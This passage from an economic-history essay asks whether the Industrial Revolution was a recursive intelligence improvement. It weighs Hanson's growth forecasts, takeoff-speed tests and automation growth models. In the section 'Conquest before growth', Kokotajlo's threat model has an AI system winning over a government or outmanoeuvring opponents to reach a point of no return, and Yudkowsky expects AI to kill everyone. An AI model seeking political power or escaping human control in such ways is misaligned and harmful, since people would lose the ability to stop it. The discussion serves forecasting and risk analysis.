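| People and ideas | Yes, until births fell | No, it added minds | Almost, but it relied on parents' choices | Yes, until births fell | A generation or more |

All four loops pass the first test, although some fed back slowly. None passes the third, because people had to design the engines and learn to work the lathes. The loop between people and ideas came closest, since it produced its own inventors until births fell.

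The fourth test is less clear. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2008 debate that human knowledge had built on itself with a k above one while brains stayed roughly constant. Britain's steady growth after 1830 fits this, but it also depended on more births and more coal, so it doesn't show how much growth ideas alone could have produced. Jones's estimate of how fast ideas become harder to find implies that progress slows sharply if the number of researchers stays constant. The economy as a whole passes the test, but ideas alone would probably not have kept growth steady.

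On the fifth test, the loops were slow and hardly sped up. The fuel efficiency of steam engines improved at nearly the same rate after Smeaton as before him, and each new mechanic still had to grow up and learn the trade.

### Whether people became better thinkers

The case that the Industrial Revolution fails the second test starts with Yudkowsky's argument that people earned compound returns on farming, science and computers but could not use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms. These algorithms are roughly the rules by which neural circuits work. A cotton master could spend his profits on a second mill or his son's education, but not on making his son's brain faster.

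A commenter in the 2008 debate objected that brains do change. Adults grow some new brain cells, and blind people who read Braille use more of the brain for their fingers. Yudkowsky replied that he meant that the brain's way of adapting stays constant, even though its wiring changes. This seems right for the period. A child who learned to read in 1850 presumably used the same brain mechanisms as one who learned to spin in 1750. Gregory Clark has suggested that the English evolved more patience and more industrious habits between 1200 and 1800. Yudkowsky doubted this and thought that, even if true, the change would be small compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and a person.

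Better schooling and food could have helped people make better use of the same brains, but most such changes came too late to explain the start of the Industrial Revolution. Growth in British output per person sped up after 1780 and reached modern rates only after 1830.

| Change | When | Before, during or after the acceleration | Did it feed back into invention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent law and learned societies | From 1624 and 1660 | Before | Yes, by rewarding and spreading ideas |
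| Professional engineers | From the 1760s | During | Yes |
| Literacy | Slow rise from the 1750s, almost universal by 1900 | Mostly after | Weakly at first |
| Schooling for all | From the 1870s | After | Yes, but later |
| Better food and health | From the late nineteenth century | After | Plausibly |
| Research laboratories | From the late nineteenth century | After | Yes |
| Higher test scores | Twentieth century | After | With no visible effect on growth |

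From 1754 English couples had to sign the marriage register or make a mark, which gives historians a crude measure of literacy. About 60 per cent of grooms could sign in the mid-eighteenth century, and about two-thirds around 1840. The share of brides who could sign rose more, from under 40 per cent to about half, but few women worked as engineers or mechanics. School attendance became compulsory only in 1880. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) attribute Britain's lead to craftsmen who could adapt and improve new machines, most of whom had learned their trade in workshops. Literacy may have mattered more for this small group than for the population, so the national figures cannot rule out an effect on invention.

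The big improvement in children's nutrition and health also came after industrialisation and was largely a result of it. Height partly reflects how well children ate and how often they were ill, both of which also affect brain development. Poor boys were getting shorter in the late eighteenth century, just as growth was picking up. British men born in the 1990s are about ten centimetres taller than those born in the 1890s.

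The rise in test scores came later still. Psychologists call it the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who found that Americans' average IQ rose by about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points a decade. Scores cannot have risen at that pace since the Industrial Revolution, because extending the trend back to 1800 would put the average at about 61 by the standards of 1930, which is implausible for people who would soon build the railways. Much of the rise probably reflects practice with abstract questions.

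*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) suggests that IQ scores have risen because societies have given people better tools for thinking. If so, the rise is a case of a society's products improving its members' minds. But American income per person grew by about 2 per cent a year while scores rose, the same rate as before. Better thinking may have helped offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but it did not speed up growth.

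Patents and learned societies had existed for over a century before growth changed, so they cannot by themselves explain why it changed when it did. Parliament gave patents a basis in statute in 1624, and the Royal Society dates from 1660. *The Rise of the Engineer* (Hanlon 2022) describes patent law as largely stable between 1700 and the reform of 1852, which cut fees and raised the number of patents from several hundred a year to several thousand. These institutions probably helped, since they brought craftsmen and scientists together and paid some of them.

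Research laboratories appeared after growth accelerated in Britain. In the United States, Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?* dates the era of the independent professional inventor from the end of the Civil War to the beginning of the First World War, so laboratories became the main source of inventions only in the twentieth century. They did form a feedback loop, because growing firms paid for more research. But the steep rise in the number of researchers since the 1930s did not raise growth.

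### Engineers as a new kind of inventor

The engineer is the strongest candidate, because the profession appeared at about the right time. In the mid-eighteenth century, most people who patented machines were manufacturers improving their own trade's equipment. Larger projects often went to novices. Parliament chose Charles Labelye to build Westminster Bridge, though he had never overseen a major project. According to Hanlon, this would have been unthinkable by 1800, because men such as John Smeaton and John Rennie had established firms that designed things for a living and trained their successors.

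Hanlon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, first checked what engineers did by comparing 439 biographies of engineers with biographies of manufacturers and scientists. "Design" is the verb that most distinguishes the engineers' biographies. The manufacturers' biographies stand out for "sell" and "expand", and the scientists' for "publish" and "graduate".

He then hand-matched the 11,243 English patents filed between 1700 and 1849 to 8,328 inventors. Engineers filed almost none before 1760, about 10 per cent in the first decade of the nineteenth century and 20 per cent in the 1840s. In a separate set of later patents, their share was just under 30 per cent by the 1860s. Engineers filed an average of 2.07 patents each, compared with 1.52 for all inventors.

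Engineers' patents were also better on most measures. After 1852 an owner had to pay £50 to keep a patent in force beyond three years, at a time when the average worker earned about £33 a year. Only 18 per cent of owners paid, but the fee was about 4.6 percentage points more likely to be paid on patents with an engineer among the inventors. Engineers also worked with others more often. About 11 per cent of all patents had more than one inventor, and patents involving an engineer were 4 to 7 percentage points more likely to.

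Talented people may have been more likely to become engineers. Hanlon therefore followed 380 inventors who had several patents and described themselves as engineers on at least one. Joseph Bramah, for example, patented as a cabinet maker in 1778 and as an engine maker from 1785, and called himself an engineer only from 1795, the year of his hydraulic press. After they began calling themselves engineers, inventors filed about 0.25 more patents a year, a large rise when the average was 0.32.

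Part of this gain is an artefact, because an inventor could enter the data as an engineer only by filing a patent. Excluding the first year reduces the gain to 0.07 a year, and Hanlon expects the true gain to be between the two figures. The lower figure is still a gain of about a fifth. However, men may also have started calling themselves engineers because their inventions had begun to succeed.

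If each generation of engineers had trained a more inventive one, engineers' lead over other inventors should have widened, but it narrowed. Engineers filed about 1.0 more patents each than comparable inventors between 1770 and 1789, 0.8 more between 1790 and 1809, 0.3 more between 1810 and 1829, and 0.4 more between 1830 and 1849. This test is rough, because the early figures have wide margins of error and other inventors may have been copying the engineers' methods, but there is no sign here of inventors getting better at an increasing rate.

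The number of inventors changed much more than what each produced. Hanlon's comparisons include 652 inventors for 1770 to 1789 and 4,215 for 1830 to 1849, a rise of more than sixfold while the population roughly doubled. Engineers filed a fifth of patents in the 1840s. If they had filed only about 1.4 each, like other inventors, the total would have been 6 or 7 per cent lower. That calculation ignores the higher quality of engineers' patents and any help they gave to others, but it suggests Britain invented more mainly because more people were inventing.

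The engineering profession may still help explain why Britain pulled ahead. In French patents from 1791 to 1843, engineers were also more productive than other inventors, but their share did not rise sharply, and many of them had come from Britain.

Hanlon's theory of how engineers affected growth also describes something less than an explosion. He applies Adam Smith's idea that specialists are more productive to inventing, and adds it to a standard growth model. The economy moves from slow growth to a faster rate and stays there. Specialising improves how people invent, but nothing in the model makes that improvement repeat. In Yudkowsky's scheme of five levels, the engineers changed metaknowledge, which is how people find things out, but not the workings of the mind.

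### A society as the thinker

Nobody in 1850 could have built a railway alone, which is a reason to doubt that the individual is the right unit of intelligence. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that people are clever mainly because they share information in communities over generations. They call such a community a collective brain, and expect it to invent faster if it has more members, connects and teaches them well, and includes people who think in different ways. On this view, the same person would look more creative in a larger or better-connected group.

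They point out that several people often invent the same thing independently, as with calculus and the telephone, which suggests the ingredients were already circulating. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares inventors to neurons, since a thought does not depend on any particular neuron. Muthukrishna has said that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart", according to LSE's *our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016).

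Some of the evidence for the theory is quite good. Henrich and Muthukrishna report a study of American patents between 1880 and 1940 in which larger counties produced more inventions per head, and the effect was stronger where the population was more diverse. People with the same surname filed more patents if they lived in a more diverse county. Small, isolated groups can also lose skills by chance, as the Tasmanians apparently lost bone tools. The higher rate of joint patents among British engineers fits the theory too.

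On this account, the collective brain also improves its members. A society passes down ways of thinking such as counting systems, fractions and standards of evidence. People who learn them solve more problems, and some of their solutions become new ways of thinking for the next generation. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe culture as rewriting the brain's software. If they are right, the knowledge loop meets the second test, and the Industrial Revolution was a case of recursive intelligence improvement.

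Tim Tyler, who had argued in 2008 that chip-making was already recursive, made a similar case in *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He accepted that engineers' DNA had not changed over the past century, but argued that their "cultural software" had improved dramatically, and cited the Flynn effect as the result. He thought the improving system was people together with their culture, machines and networks. He therefore found it crude to picture a human era followed by a machine era, because machines had been taking over more of the work all along.

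Tyler gives no figures for how much of the improvement in engineering came from better-equipped minds. This matters because a society can invent more by having more inventors, without anyone thinking better. Hanlon's patent data suggest that most of the increase in invention came this way. The best evidence that society became smarter, not just larger, is the change in how engineers worked, and that change was modest.

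Collective intelligence is also hard to measure. Henrich and Muthukrishna define being smarter as being better at solving the problems of one's own society. By that standard, a Victorian engineer and a forager would each do badly in the other's society, so the definition cannot be used to show that intelligence rose between 1750 and 1850.

The theory can also accommodate both Britain's success and the lack of invention in far more populous China, because nobody knows the best level of connection in advance. Too much connection can slow invention, since everyone adopts the first good solution. Electric cars, for example, made up over a third of American production in 1900 and largely disappeared after Ford's Model T arrived in 1908.

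AI researchers have the same disagreement. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that most tests of AI systems measure one agent working alone, and that developers might build quite different systems if they aimed to match the intelligence of groups. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) goes further, arguing that every earlier intelligence explosion produced a new social unit of thought rather than better individual brains.

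If intelligence is measured in individual people, the Industrial Revolution was only an improvement loop, because inventors gained better tools, more colleagues and better methods while their brains worked as before. In that case, the period is not direct evidence of how fast minds that redesign themselves would improve, so it doesn't support or undermine the case for an intelligence explosion.

If the unit that improves itself is a whole society, the Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case of recursive intelligence improvement, and it raised output per person by one to two per cent a year. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that a mind improving itself should either stall or explode. But on this reading, the process began long before 1760. Tyler dated the start of the intelligence explosion to the first animal brains, and a process that old cannot explain why growth changed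 in the eighteenth century.

The person is the better unit for testing Good's argument, because the argument depends on each designer being more able than the last. A society that grows by adding equally able designers doesn't meet that condition. The larger verdict is the same for either unit, though. The Industrial Revolution fails the third and fifth tests both ways, because a society consists of people who take about two decades to grow up.

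### Writing, printing and cleverer children

Writing is the hardest case for separating tools from minds. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the whole economy, and conclude that the system was more intelligent than he was. Without his tablets, the scribe would have no better memory than a farmer, which makes writing look like a tool. But he would still be skilled at arithmetic, so part of what his society had invented was in his head.

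Writing therefore partly passes the second test even if the unit is the person. It does much worse on the others. Learning arithmetic does not give a person's children a head start, and each new scribe had to spend years learning the same signs. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and by Kremer's figures world population grew by less than 0.1 per cent a year from its invention until 1600, so if this was recursive improvement, it was far too slow for anyone to notice.

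The printing press connected more minds, so it is a natural example of a collective brain improving itself. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Germany by about 1450. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of English productivity growth to around 1600, so printing could have contributed to it. Yet Chinese printers had used movable type since the eleventh century without setting off an industrial revolution.

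The feedback from printed knowledge to better presses was also very slow, taking more than 350 years. Presses helped spread the knowledge that went into the steam engine, and the engine then improved the press. Printers were still using hand presses, which made roughly 250 impressions an hour, when *The Times* switched to Friedrich Koenig's steam press in 1814. That machine made about 1,100. Printing passes the first test and, if the society is the unit, the second. It still needed authors, readers and mechanics from outside the loop.

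A programme to breed cleverer children would pass the second test even on the strictest reading, because it would change the brain itself. The real eugenic programmes of the twentieth century, in which governments sterilised people by force, were cruel and rested on bad science. As a thought experiment, though, such a programme shows that a process can be recursive without being fast. Each generation could use its greater ability to run the programme better, creating the kind of loop Good described with children in place of machines, but each cycle would take decades.

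Tyler argued that something like a recursive loop of improving intelligence had already happened, since our ancestors used their brains to choose mates and so influenced the brains of their descendants. Yudkowsky answered that choosing a clever partner only makes natural selection favour some traits more strongly. People don't choose partners by predicting which mutations will be useful in ten generations, so mate choice may have made brains larger without anyone deliberately designing them.

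Another commenter asked Yudkowsky whether a person rewriting the genes that build the brain would count as recursive. Yudkowsky expected slow returns, partly because scientists understand little about how genes shape the brain and partly because the children take 18 years to grow up. He thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 would transform society but would not be an intelligence explosion.

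A third commenter thought that a gain of 5 per cent per generation might be enough, because people might need only a handful of generations before they could build something faster than themselves. At that rate, people would be about 28 per cent more able after five generations, or roughly a century. Doubling their ability would take 14 generations, or about 280 years, so a programme that began in 1712, the year of Newcomen's engine, would have doubled it in the 1990s.

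## The argument that growth jumped before and could jump again

The Industrial Revolution can be evidence about the future even if it was not an early intelligence explosion. The argument from precedent depends only on the change in the growth rate, whatever caused it. It has three premises:

1. The growth rate of world output has risen many-fold at least once, with industry, and perhaps also with farming.
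2. Nothing economists know shows that such rises are over.
3. Advanced AI is a plausible trigger for another.

Anyone who accepts all three should give another large rise a real probability. The argument doesn't include a date or size for that rise, but Hanson proposed both in 2008.

### Hanson's forecast

Hanson explained his forecast to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Farming made economic growth about 250 times as fast as it had been under hunting. Industry then made it about 60 times as fast as under farming, cutting the doubling time of world output from about 900 years to about 15. If the next jump followed the same pattern, he wrote, the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth it would be doubling annually, and in the two years after that it might grow a million-fold.

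Dividing 900 by 15 gives 60, but the forecast does not follow from that ratio. The table applies both past speed-ups to three starting points.

| Doubling time before the jump | 60 times as fast | 250 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years (the figure in Hanson's article) | 91 days | 22 days |
| 21 years (growth of 3.4% a year, the world's rate in 2025) | 128 days | 31 days |
| 6.3 years (the industrial mode in his preferred model) | 38 days | 9 days |

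Only the last row gives roughly a week to a month. Hanson may have started from the 6.3-year doubling time that the economy is approaching in his model, though the world economy has never grown that fast.

At today's growth rate, a 60-fold speed-up would make the economy double about every four months and grow sevenfold in a year. Explosive growth, at 30 per cent a year, requires only about an eightfold speed-up. Growth would therefore still be explosive if the next speed-up were a seventh as large as the precedent suggests.

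The size of the past jump also depends on the starting point. Hanson compares industrial growth with the average over the previous seven thousand years. But in De Long's estimates, world output doubled in about 270 years between 1400 and 1674, so farming economies were already growing much faster than that average. Cutting the doubling time from 270 years to 15 is an 18-fold speed-up. The same factor today would make output double about every 14 months, which is slower than Hanson's forecast but faster than any growth on record.

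Hanson's reasoning about dates is weaker. By his count, the economy doubled nine times under hunting and seven times under farming, and had doubled ten times under industry by 2008, so a new era might be overdue. If industry lasted for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the next era would begin around 2075. But six more doublings at 15 years each would take until about 2098. Hanson gave no reason why eras should last for a similar number of doublings and said any such reason was unknown.

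### The argument from ignorance

Davidson makes a more cautious version of the argument that does not rely on the pattern. He points out that growth has risen a lot over history and that economists do not fully agree on why. Without a better understanding of the causes, he argues, it would be strange to rule out another rise, and about 120 years of steady growth in the richest countries is too short a record to justify ruling one out. From the growth figures alone, he would not expect explosive growth by 2100, but he would not confidently rule it out either. He gives more weight to the recent trend, which rests on better data, when forecasting the next few years, and more to the long acceleration when forecasting further ahead.

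Ignorance alone does not give a probability of another jump, and estimates based on the past depend heavily on how one counts. If there have been two jumps in the two million years since hunting began, counting by years puts the chance of another by 2100 at less than one in ten thousand. Counting by the 26 doublings on Hanson's list, there has been one jump for every 13 doublings. World output would double about three and a half times by 2100 at its present growth rate, so the chance would be about 24 per cent, or about 13 per cent if farming does not count as a jump.

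The second way of counting makes more sense if jumps come from what people do and invent, because most of that activity is recent, and less sense if jumps depend on rare accidents. Choosing between the two ways requires some idea of what causes a jump, which the argument from ignorance was meant to make unnecessary.

Given our ignorance about future growth, it could slow down as well as speed up. Growth fell back after the booms in Holland and elsewhere, and Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible too.

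Economists who forecast growth give very little weight to another jump. In the survey that Davidson considers the most comprehensive, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1 per cent. But the survey gave them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, did not mention AI and had no questions about outcomes they thought less than 10 per cent likely. They rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The survey is good evidence that economists expect the twentieth-century trend to continue, but weak evidence that they have considered and rejected a break from it.

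### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Psychologists use the term "outside view" for forecasting from the record of similar cases while ignoring the details of one's own. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by planning each trip, because detailed plans tend to be too optimistic. Hanson argued in 2008 that forecasters should forecast the next jump in growth the same way. He expected people to find reasons why this case was an exception, as investors had done with internet companies.

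Yudkowsky answered with an idea from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had found a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment at a time when the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it let inflation rise to create jobs, employers and workers began to expect higher prices, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded in 1976 that a statistical pattern can be relied on to predict the effects of a new policy only if the behaviour behind it stays the same.

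Yudkowsky argued that every historical growth rate depended on brains of nearly constant design. Minds running a million times as fast as human ones would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. He saw no reason they should take as long as people do to develop the next computer chip. He thought even Hanson's startling forecast would be too low because it accounted for more minds but not for faster or better ones.

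Yudkowsky also objected that people compare AI with different sets of past cases. Hanson compared it with farming and industry, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it with the steady improvement of computer chips. A commenter online grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has ever come true. Yudkowsky argued that the outside view works for shopping because this Christmas is much like the last one, and that disagreement over the right comparison suggests no past case is close enough. He also thought nobody knew enough to say the next doubling time would be between a month and a year.

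Hanson's main defence, written before the 2013 paper, is that because people can invent a new theory for anything, theories about distant events should use ideas that have already proved useful on familiar ones. When he read a draft of the paper, he added that he had left better minds out of his model of copied brains because every model leaves things out, and that the omission did not mean their effect was negligible. Yudkowsky accepted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but not that forecasting from past cases was therefore the better method.

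Yudkowsky is right that two cases, one of them known mostly from guesses about ancient populations, cannot support a forecast as precise as a week or a month. But his criticism does not make a jump less likely. If AI changes what growth depends on, the steady growth of the past century is also a poor guide. The argument for a jump then depends mostly on the claim that AI could trigger one, and less on the historical record.

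### Why AI might be a trigger

Few important inventions have changed the growth rate as farming and industry did. Hanson lists fire, writing, computers and plastics among those that did not. He argued in the IEEE Spectrum article that improving one part of the economy is never enough to change the growth rate. Even machines that could build almost anything would mainly make manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10 per cent of American output. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so a machine that could replace human work would affect nearly every part of the economy.

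People have been replacing workers with machines for centuries without such a jump. Hanson explained this by comparing tasks to a landscape, in which the tasks people do best are high ground and the tasks machines do best are under water. As machines improve, the water rises. So far it has covered a little land at a time, and the remaining human tasks have become more valuable, as car designers' work did when factories began to mass-produce cars. But if many tasks lie at nearly the same height, a small further rise will cover them all. Machines close to human ability might be near such a plateau. Nobody can inspect the landscape in advance, so the analogy explains how a jump could happen but doesn't show that one will.

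In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) base the case for another jump in growth on research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast, or roughly 20-fold each year, because companies are using more computing power, training models more efficiently and finding better ways to use finished models. If AI did 1 per cent as much research as people and its research grew at that pace, it would do a fifth as much as people after one year and four times as much after two.

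This gives a reason to expect a sudden change in research, which the two earlier jumps do not provide. It also assumes that trends will continue up to human ability and beyond, and that AI work will be a good substitute for human work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed-up to be greatest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and much smaller where experiments are slow, as in particle physics and drug development. Whether faster research would make the whole economy grow faster is a separate question, which economists study with models of automation.

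### Slow spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, which is usually the slowest step. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face the same limit, because firms and laws cannot change as fast as software.

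The history of steam supports them, since steam made its largest contribution to British growth about a century after Watt's patent. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt go further and argue that a major new technology can lower output at first, because firms have to pay to reorganise before they benefit from it.

The Industrial Revolution still raised the growth rate, but the rise took several generations because new technology spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's point is therefore a strong objection to a sudden jump in growth but a weaker one to an eventual rise.

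AI may also spread faster than steam did. Hanson wrote in the IEEE Spectrum article that once someone had trained the first machine worker, training another would cost no more than a software update, whereas a mechanic needed years of training. Christiano expects companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier products. Firms that buy these products would still need time to adapt, but a company that uses AI from the start can grow without having to redesign an old factory. AI research could also speed up inside a few companies before most of the economy had changed.

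### Whether the Industrial Revolution was itself a fast takeoff

The Industrial Revolution was slow in calendar time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the idea of different takeoff speeds, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A fair comparison has to allow for how slowly everything happened in a farming economy.

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test that does this. A takeoff is slow if a complete four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. He expects a slow takeoff because he thinks people will build and use a weaker version of any very powerful AI a few years earlier. He has put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 per cent. In the scaled form of the test, output should not double in n years, for any n, unless it has already doubled in 4n years or less.

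AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the scaled test to estimates of world output, most of them De Long's. It found only two apparent exceptions, both in the early history of farming. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less, and the doubling from 10,000 to 4000 BC probably broke the rule too. According to the page, its spreadsheet is temporarily wrong, but recalculating from De Long's figures gives the same result. The table shows some of the doublings, assuming steady growth between his dates.

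| World output doubled between | Years it took | Shortest earlier doubling, divided by this one |
|---|---|---|
| 4220 and 3170 BC | 1,050 | About 10 |
| 1195 and 675 BC | 520 | 1.8 |
| 1401 and 1674 | 273 | 1.9 |
| 1674 and 1802 | 128 | 2.1 |
| 1802 and 1850 | 48 | 2.7 |
| 1850 and 1884 | 34 | 1.4 |
| 1884 and 1912 | 28 | 1.2 |
| 1956 and 1969 | 13 | 1.4 |

A figure above 4 in the last column would mean a fast takeoff. The Industrial Revolution's highest figure is 2.7, in the first half of the nineteenth century. The result for Britain alone is similar. On the growth rates of Broadberry and colleagues, its total output doubled between 1700 and about 1792, again by about 1831 and again by about 1860. The second doubling was 2.4 times as fast as the first. The start of farming counts as a fast takeoff only if the figures for prehistory are roughly right.

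The rise in growth still looks quick when measured in farming-era doublings. Output took 273 years to double in the period ending in 1674, and only 28 years in the doubling that began in 1884. The roughly 210 years between those dates are less than a quarter of Hanson's 900-year doubling time for the farming era. A quarter of today's doubling time is about five years, so an equally quick change now would take world growth from its ordinary rate to a far higher one in about that time. This is fairly close to Hanson's figure of three years, which starts from a 15-year doubling time.

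However, 210 years is more than three-quarters of the 273-year doubling just before the change. On that scale, an equivalent change now would take about 16 years. The estimate is five years if the Industrial Revolution is compared with all of farming history, and 16 if it is compared with only the last few centuries of farming, because growth had been picking up before industry. Both are too long for a fast takeoff, which Bostrom defines as taking minutes to days, even if the term is extended to cover months.

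Christiano's "slow" takeoff can also be very quick. World output doubled in about 13 years in the 1950s and 1960s, so under the scaled test the next doubling could take little more than three years, and the one after that less than one. The world could go from ordinary growth to annual doubling in about four years and still count as slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting gradual change like the farming and industrial revolutions, with one invention leading to the next over decades or centuries. That fits his view of how invention works, but in his growth forecast the whole economy is doubling every year within three years of the first signs.

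Whether AI would pass the test depends on how fast its output grows. A reply to the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers the case in which AI can do any work that people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. In the four years before that, AI output grows from about 1 to 100 per cent of human output, which with a little growth in human output is enough to double the total, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

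If AI output instead grew 20-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for AI research effort, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only about 6 per cent as much as people. Over the previous four years, total output would have grown only a few per cent more than usual, so almost nobody would see the change in the statistics until the doubling had started. The two cases suggest that the industrial precedent is a fair guide only while AI output grows no more than about threefold a year. But the second case requires output to grow as fast as research effort, and the need for factories, energy and customers would probably slow it down.

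### Conquest before growth

All of these tests use world output. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who was the corresponding author of the AI Impacts page, argues that output is a poor measure of when AI becomes dangerous. His concern is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster caused by AI. To reach that point, an AI system might need only to win over a government or outmanoeuvre a few opponents. Speeding up the world economy would take new factories, products and robots, and years of testing. It would also require AI cheap enough to replace millions of workers, whereas a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to gain political power.

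Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the oceans. World output was then still close to its old trend on a long-run graph, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He concluded that if AI resembles a faster Industrial Revolution, as Christiano had suggested, the upheaval could come before growth noticeably accelerates. He also warned against relying heavily on such comparisons.

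Christiano replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate doubles a population in 500 years. If the world's population had grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates put the increase at about 50-fold. An observer who knew the earlier record would have seen that growth had sped up.

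Kokotajlo answered that growth had been just as fast in some earlier centuries, so an observer before 1700 could have attributed it to recovery and noise. Christiano scaled the case to the present, with American output doubling in 15 years and then in seven, and Kokotajlo's observer recognising the change only at the end of the second doubling. Christiano said this scenario would not surprise him. Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a long gap between upheaval and growth, but he still considers such a gap likely with AI. Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first, partly because companies would start using new AI products before much better ones existed.

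The dates support Kokotajlo on the earliest conquests. Hernán Cortés completed his two-year conquest of Mexico in 1521, when world growth was about 0.27 per cent a year by De Long's estimates, close to its rate in the ninth century. By 1700, however, output was doubling faster than ever before, which supports Christiano on European power at that date. The conquests are also an odd precedent for the effects of a new technology, because Europeans made them with ships, guns and diseases that long predated the steam engine. Trade with the colonies may even have helped cause the later growth.

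British industry is a better example of output as a late indicator. Cotton production boomed from the 1770s, but output per person did not grow at a modern rate until after 1830. The delay is shorter when measured by total output, which accelerated earlier.

Yudkowsky takes the objection further. In a later exchange with Christiano, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. If he is right, nobody could see the disaster coming from growth figures, or predict its speed from the speed of past economic change.

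## Whether AI could restart the acceleration

The case for another rise in growth can rest on why the loop between people and ideas broke, rather than on how often growth has jumped before. The loop broke when parents in rich countries stopped responding to higher incomes by having more children. If machines could do the work of people, including researchers, companies could again turn output into more workers, without the twenty years it takes a child to grow up.

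This argument depends on machines that can replace people in most kinds of work, and nobody knows when or whether such machines will exist. It also depends on the restored feedback loop being strong enough to accelerate growth, which economists can check with much the same equations that describe Malthusian England.

### Workers that output can buy

The simplest model in Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economics, is an economy in which machines can do everything that workers do:

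Y = AK + BL

K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. A is what one machine produces in a year, measured in new machines. Today production needs both workers and machines, so a factory that doubles its machines but not its staff produces much less than twice as much. In the equation, each new machine adds as much output as the last. If A is 0.3, machines do not wear out and owners reinvest everything, output grows by 30 per cent a year without any new inventions. If A rises, so does the growth rate. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, although their wages could rise or fall.

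Natural resources would slow this down, because machines cannot make more land. If people and resources are fixed in number, growth settles at

growth of output = growth of productivity ÷ share of production due to fixed inputs

Capital's share of income is now about a third, which leaves 0.67 for labour and land. Growth of 2 per cent a year therefore needs productivity growth of 1.34 per cent (2 × 0.67). If machines replaced labour and natural resources had a share of 5 per cent, the same productivity growth would support output growth of about 27 per cent a year (1.34 ÷ 0.05). Trammell and Korinek note that the resource share is below 5 per cent and hardly rising, and that sunlight delivers energy more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. But they accept that a resource with no good substitute would eventually halt growth.

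That calculation keeps invention at its old pace. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, let the larger economy pay for more research as well. In the notation used for the older loops, their condition for accelerating growth is

λ/β + γ > 1

Here γ is the percentage by which output rises when every input that money can buy rises by one per cent. As before, λ is the effect of more research effort and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. On Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy, λ/β is about 0.32, so γ has to be above 0.68.

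This condition, λ/β > 1 − γ, also governed the loop between people and ideas, in which land was the fixed input. We can therefore use it to compare England with an automated economy.

| Economy | Inputs that growth does not add to | Their share (1 − γ) | Is 0.32 larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England before 1760 | Land | 0.54 | No |
| England in 1860, while births still followed output | Land | 0.29 | Barely |
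| Rich countries today | Labour and land | About 0.67 | No |
| Machines do all the work | Land | About 0.05 | Yes, easily |

The last row passes by a wide enough margin to allow for large errors. If β were 4.5, λ/β would be only 0.22, and the last row would still pass while the others would fail. Growth could also accelerate without machines doing all the work. With land at 0.05 and λ/β at 0.32, it would accelerate once labour's share fell from about 0.62 to below 0.27, provided that machines could do research too.

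Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that AI could speed up growth without any invention. From an estimate of how much computing the human brain does and the price of AI hardware in 2023, they calculate that $15,000 of hardware could match one brain. If software used the hardware as well as the brain uses its neurons, an economy that saved 20 per cent of its output could add digital workers fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year. This argument is much shakier than the first. If matching a brain took ten times as much hardware, their formula would require people to save their entire output. Cheaper chips would reduce the saving required, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much computing the brain does.

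They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warn against much confidence in that figure.

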